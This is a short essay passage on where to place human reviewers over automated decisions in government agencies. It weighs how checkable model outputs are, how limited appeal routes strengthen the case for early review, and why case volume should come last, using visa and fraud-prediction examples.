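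Whether a reviewer helps depends on how easily she can check the model's output. If checking takes as long as doing the task, she should do the task herself without seeing the model's answer. Some outputs can't be checked at all. A reviewer can confirm that a document is missing from a file, but she can't tell from the file whether a prediction that someone will commit fraud is correct. When such a prediction would seriously affect someone, adding a reviewer solves little, and the agency should first decide whether to use the system at all, which is the question Green raises.

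The ability to contest an outcome is a weak substitute for early review, because the person has to know what happened, understand the reason and have the energy to object. Having few ways to contest a decision should count in favour of early review more than having many counts against it. Visit visa applicants, for example, have few ways to appeal, which strengthens the case for a careful decision the first time. Someone making a consular enquiry needs less protection if they can write again.

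Case volume should be the last consideration in deciding where people sit. It affects the cost of every arrangement, but a wrongful refusal does the same harm to an applicant whether the office handles 100 claims or 100,000. An office without enough staff to confirm every refusal can still let its software approve the clear cases and leave the other applications open until a caseworker gets to them. This creates a queue, and waiting can harm applicants too, but the office can at least see how many people are waiting.
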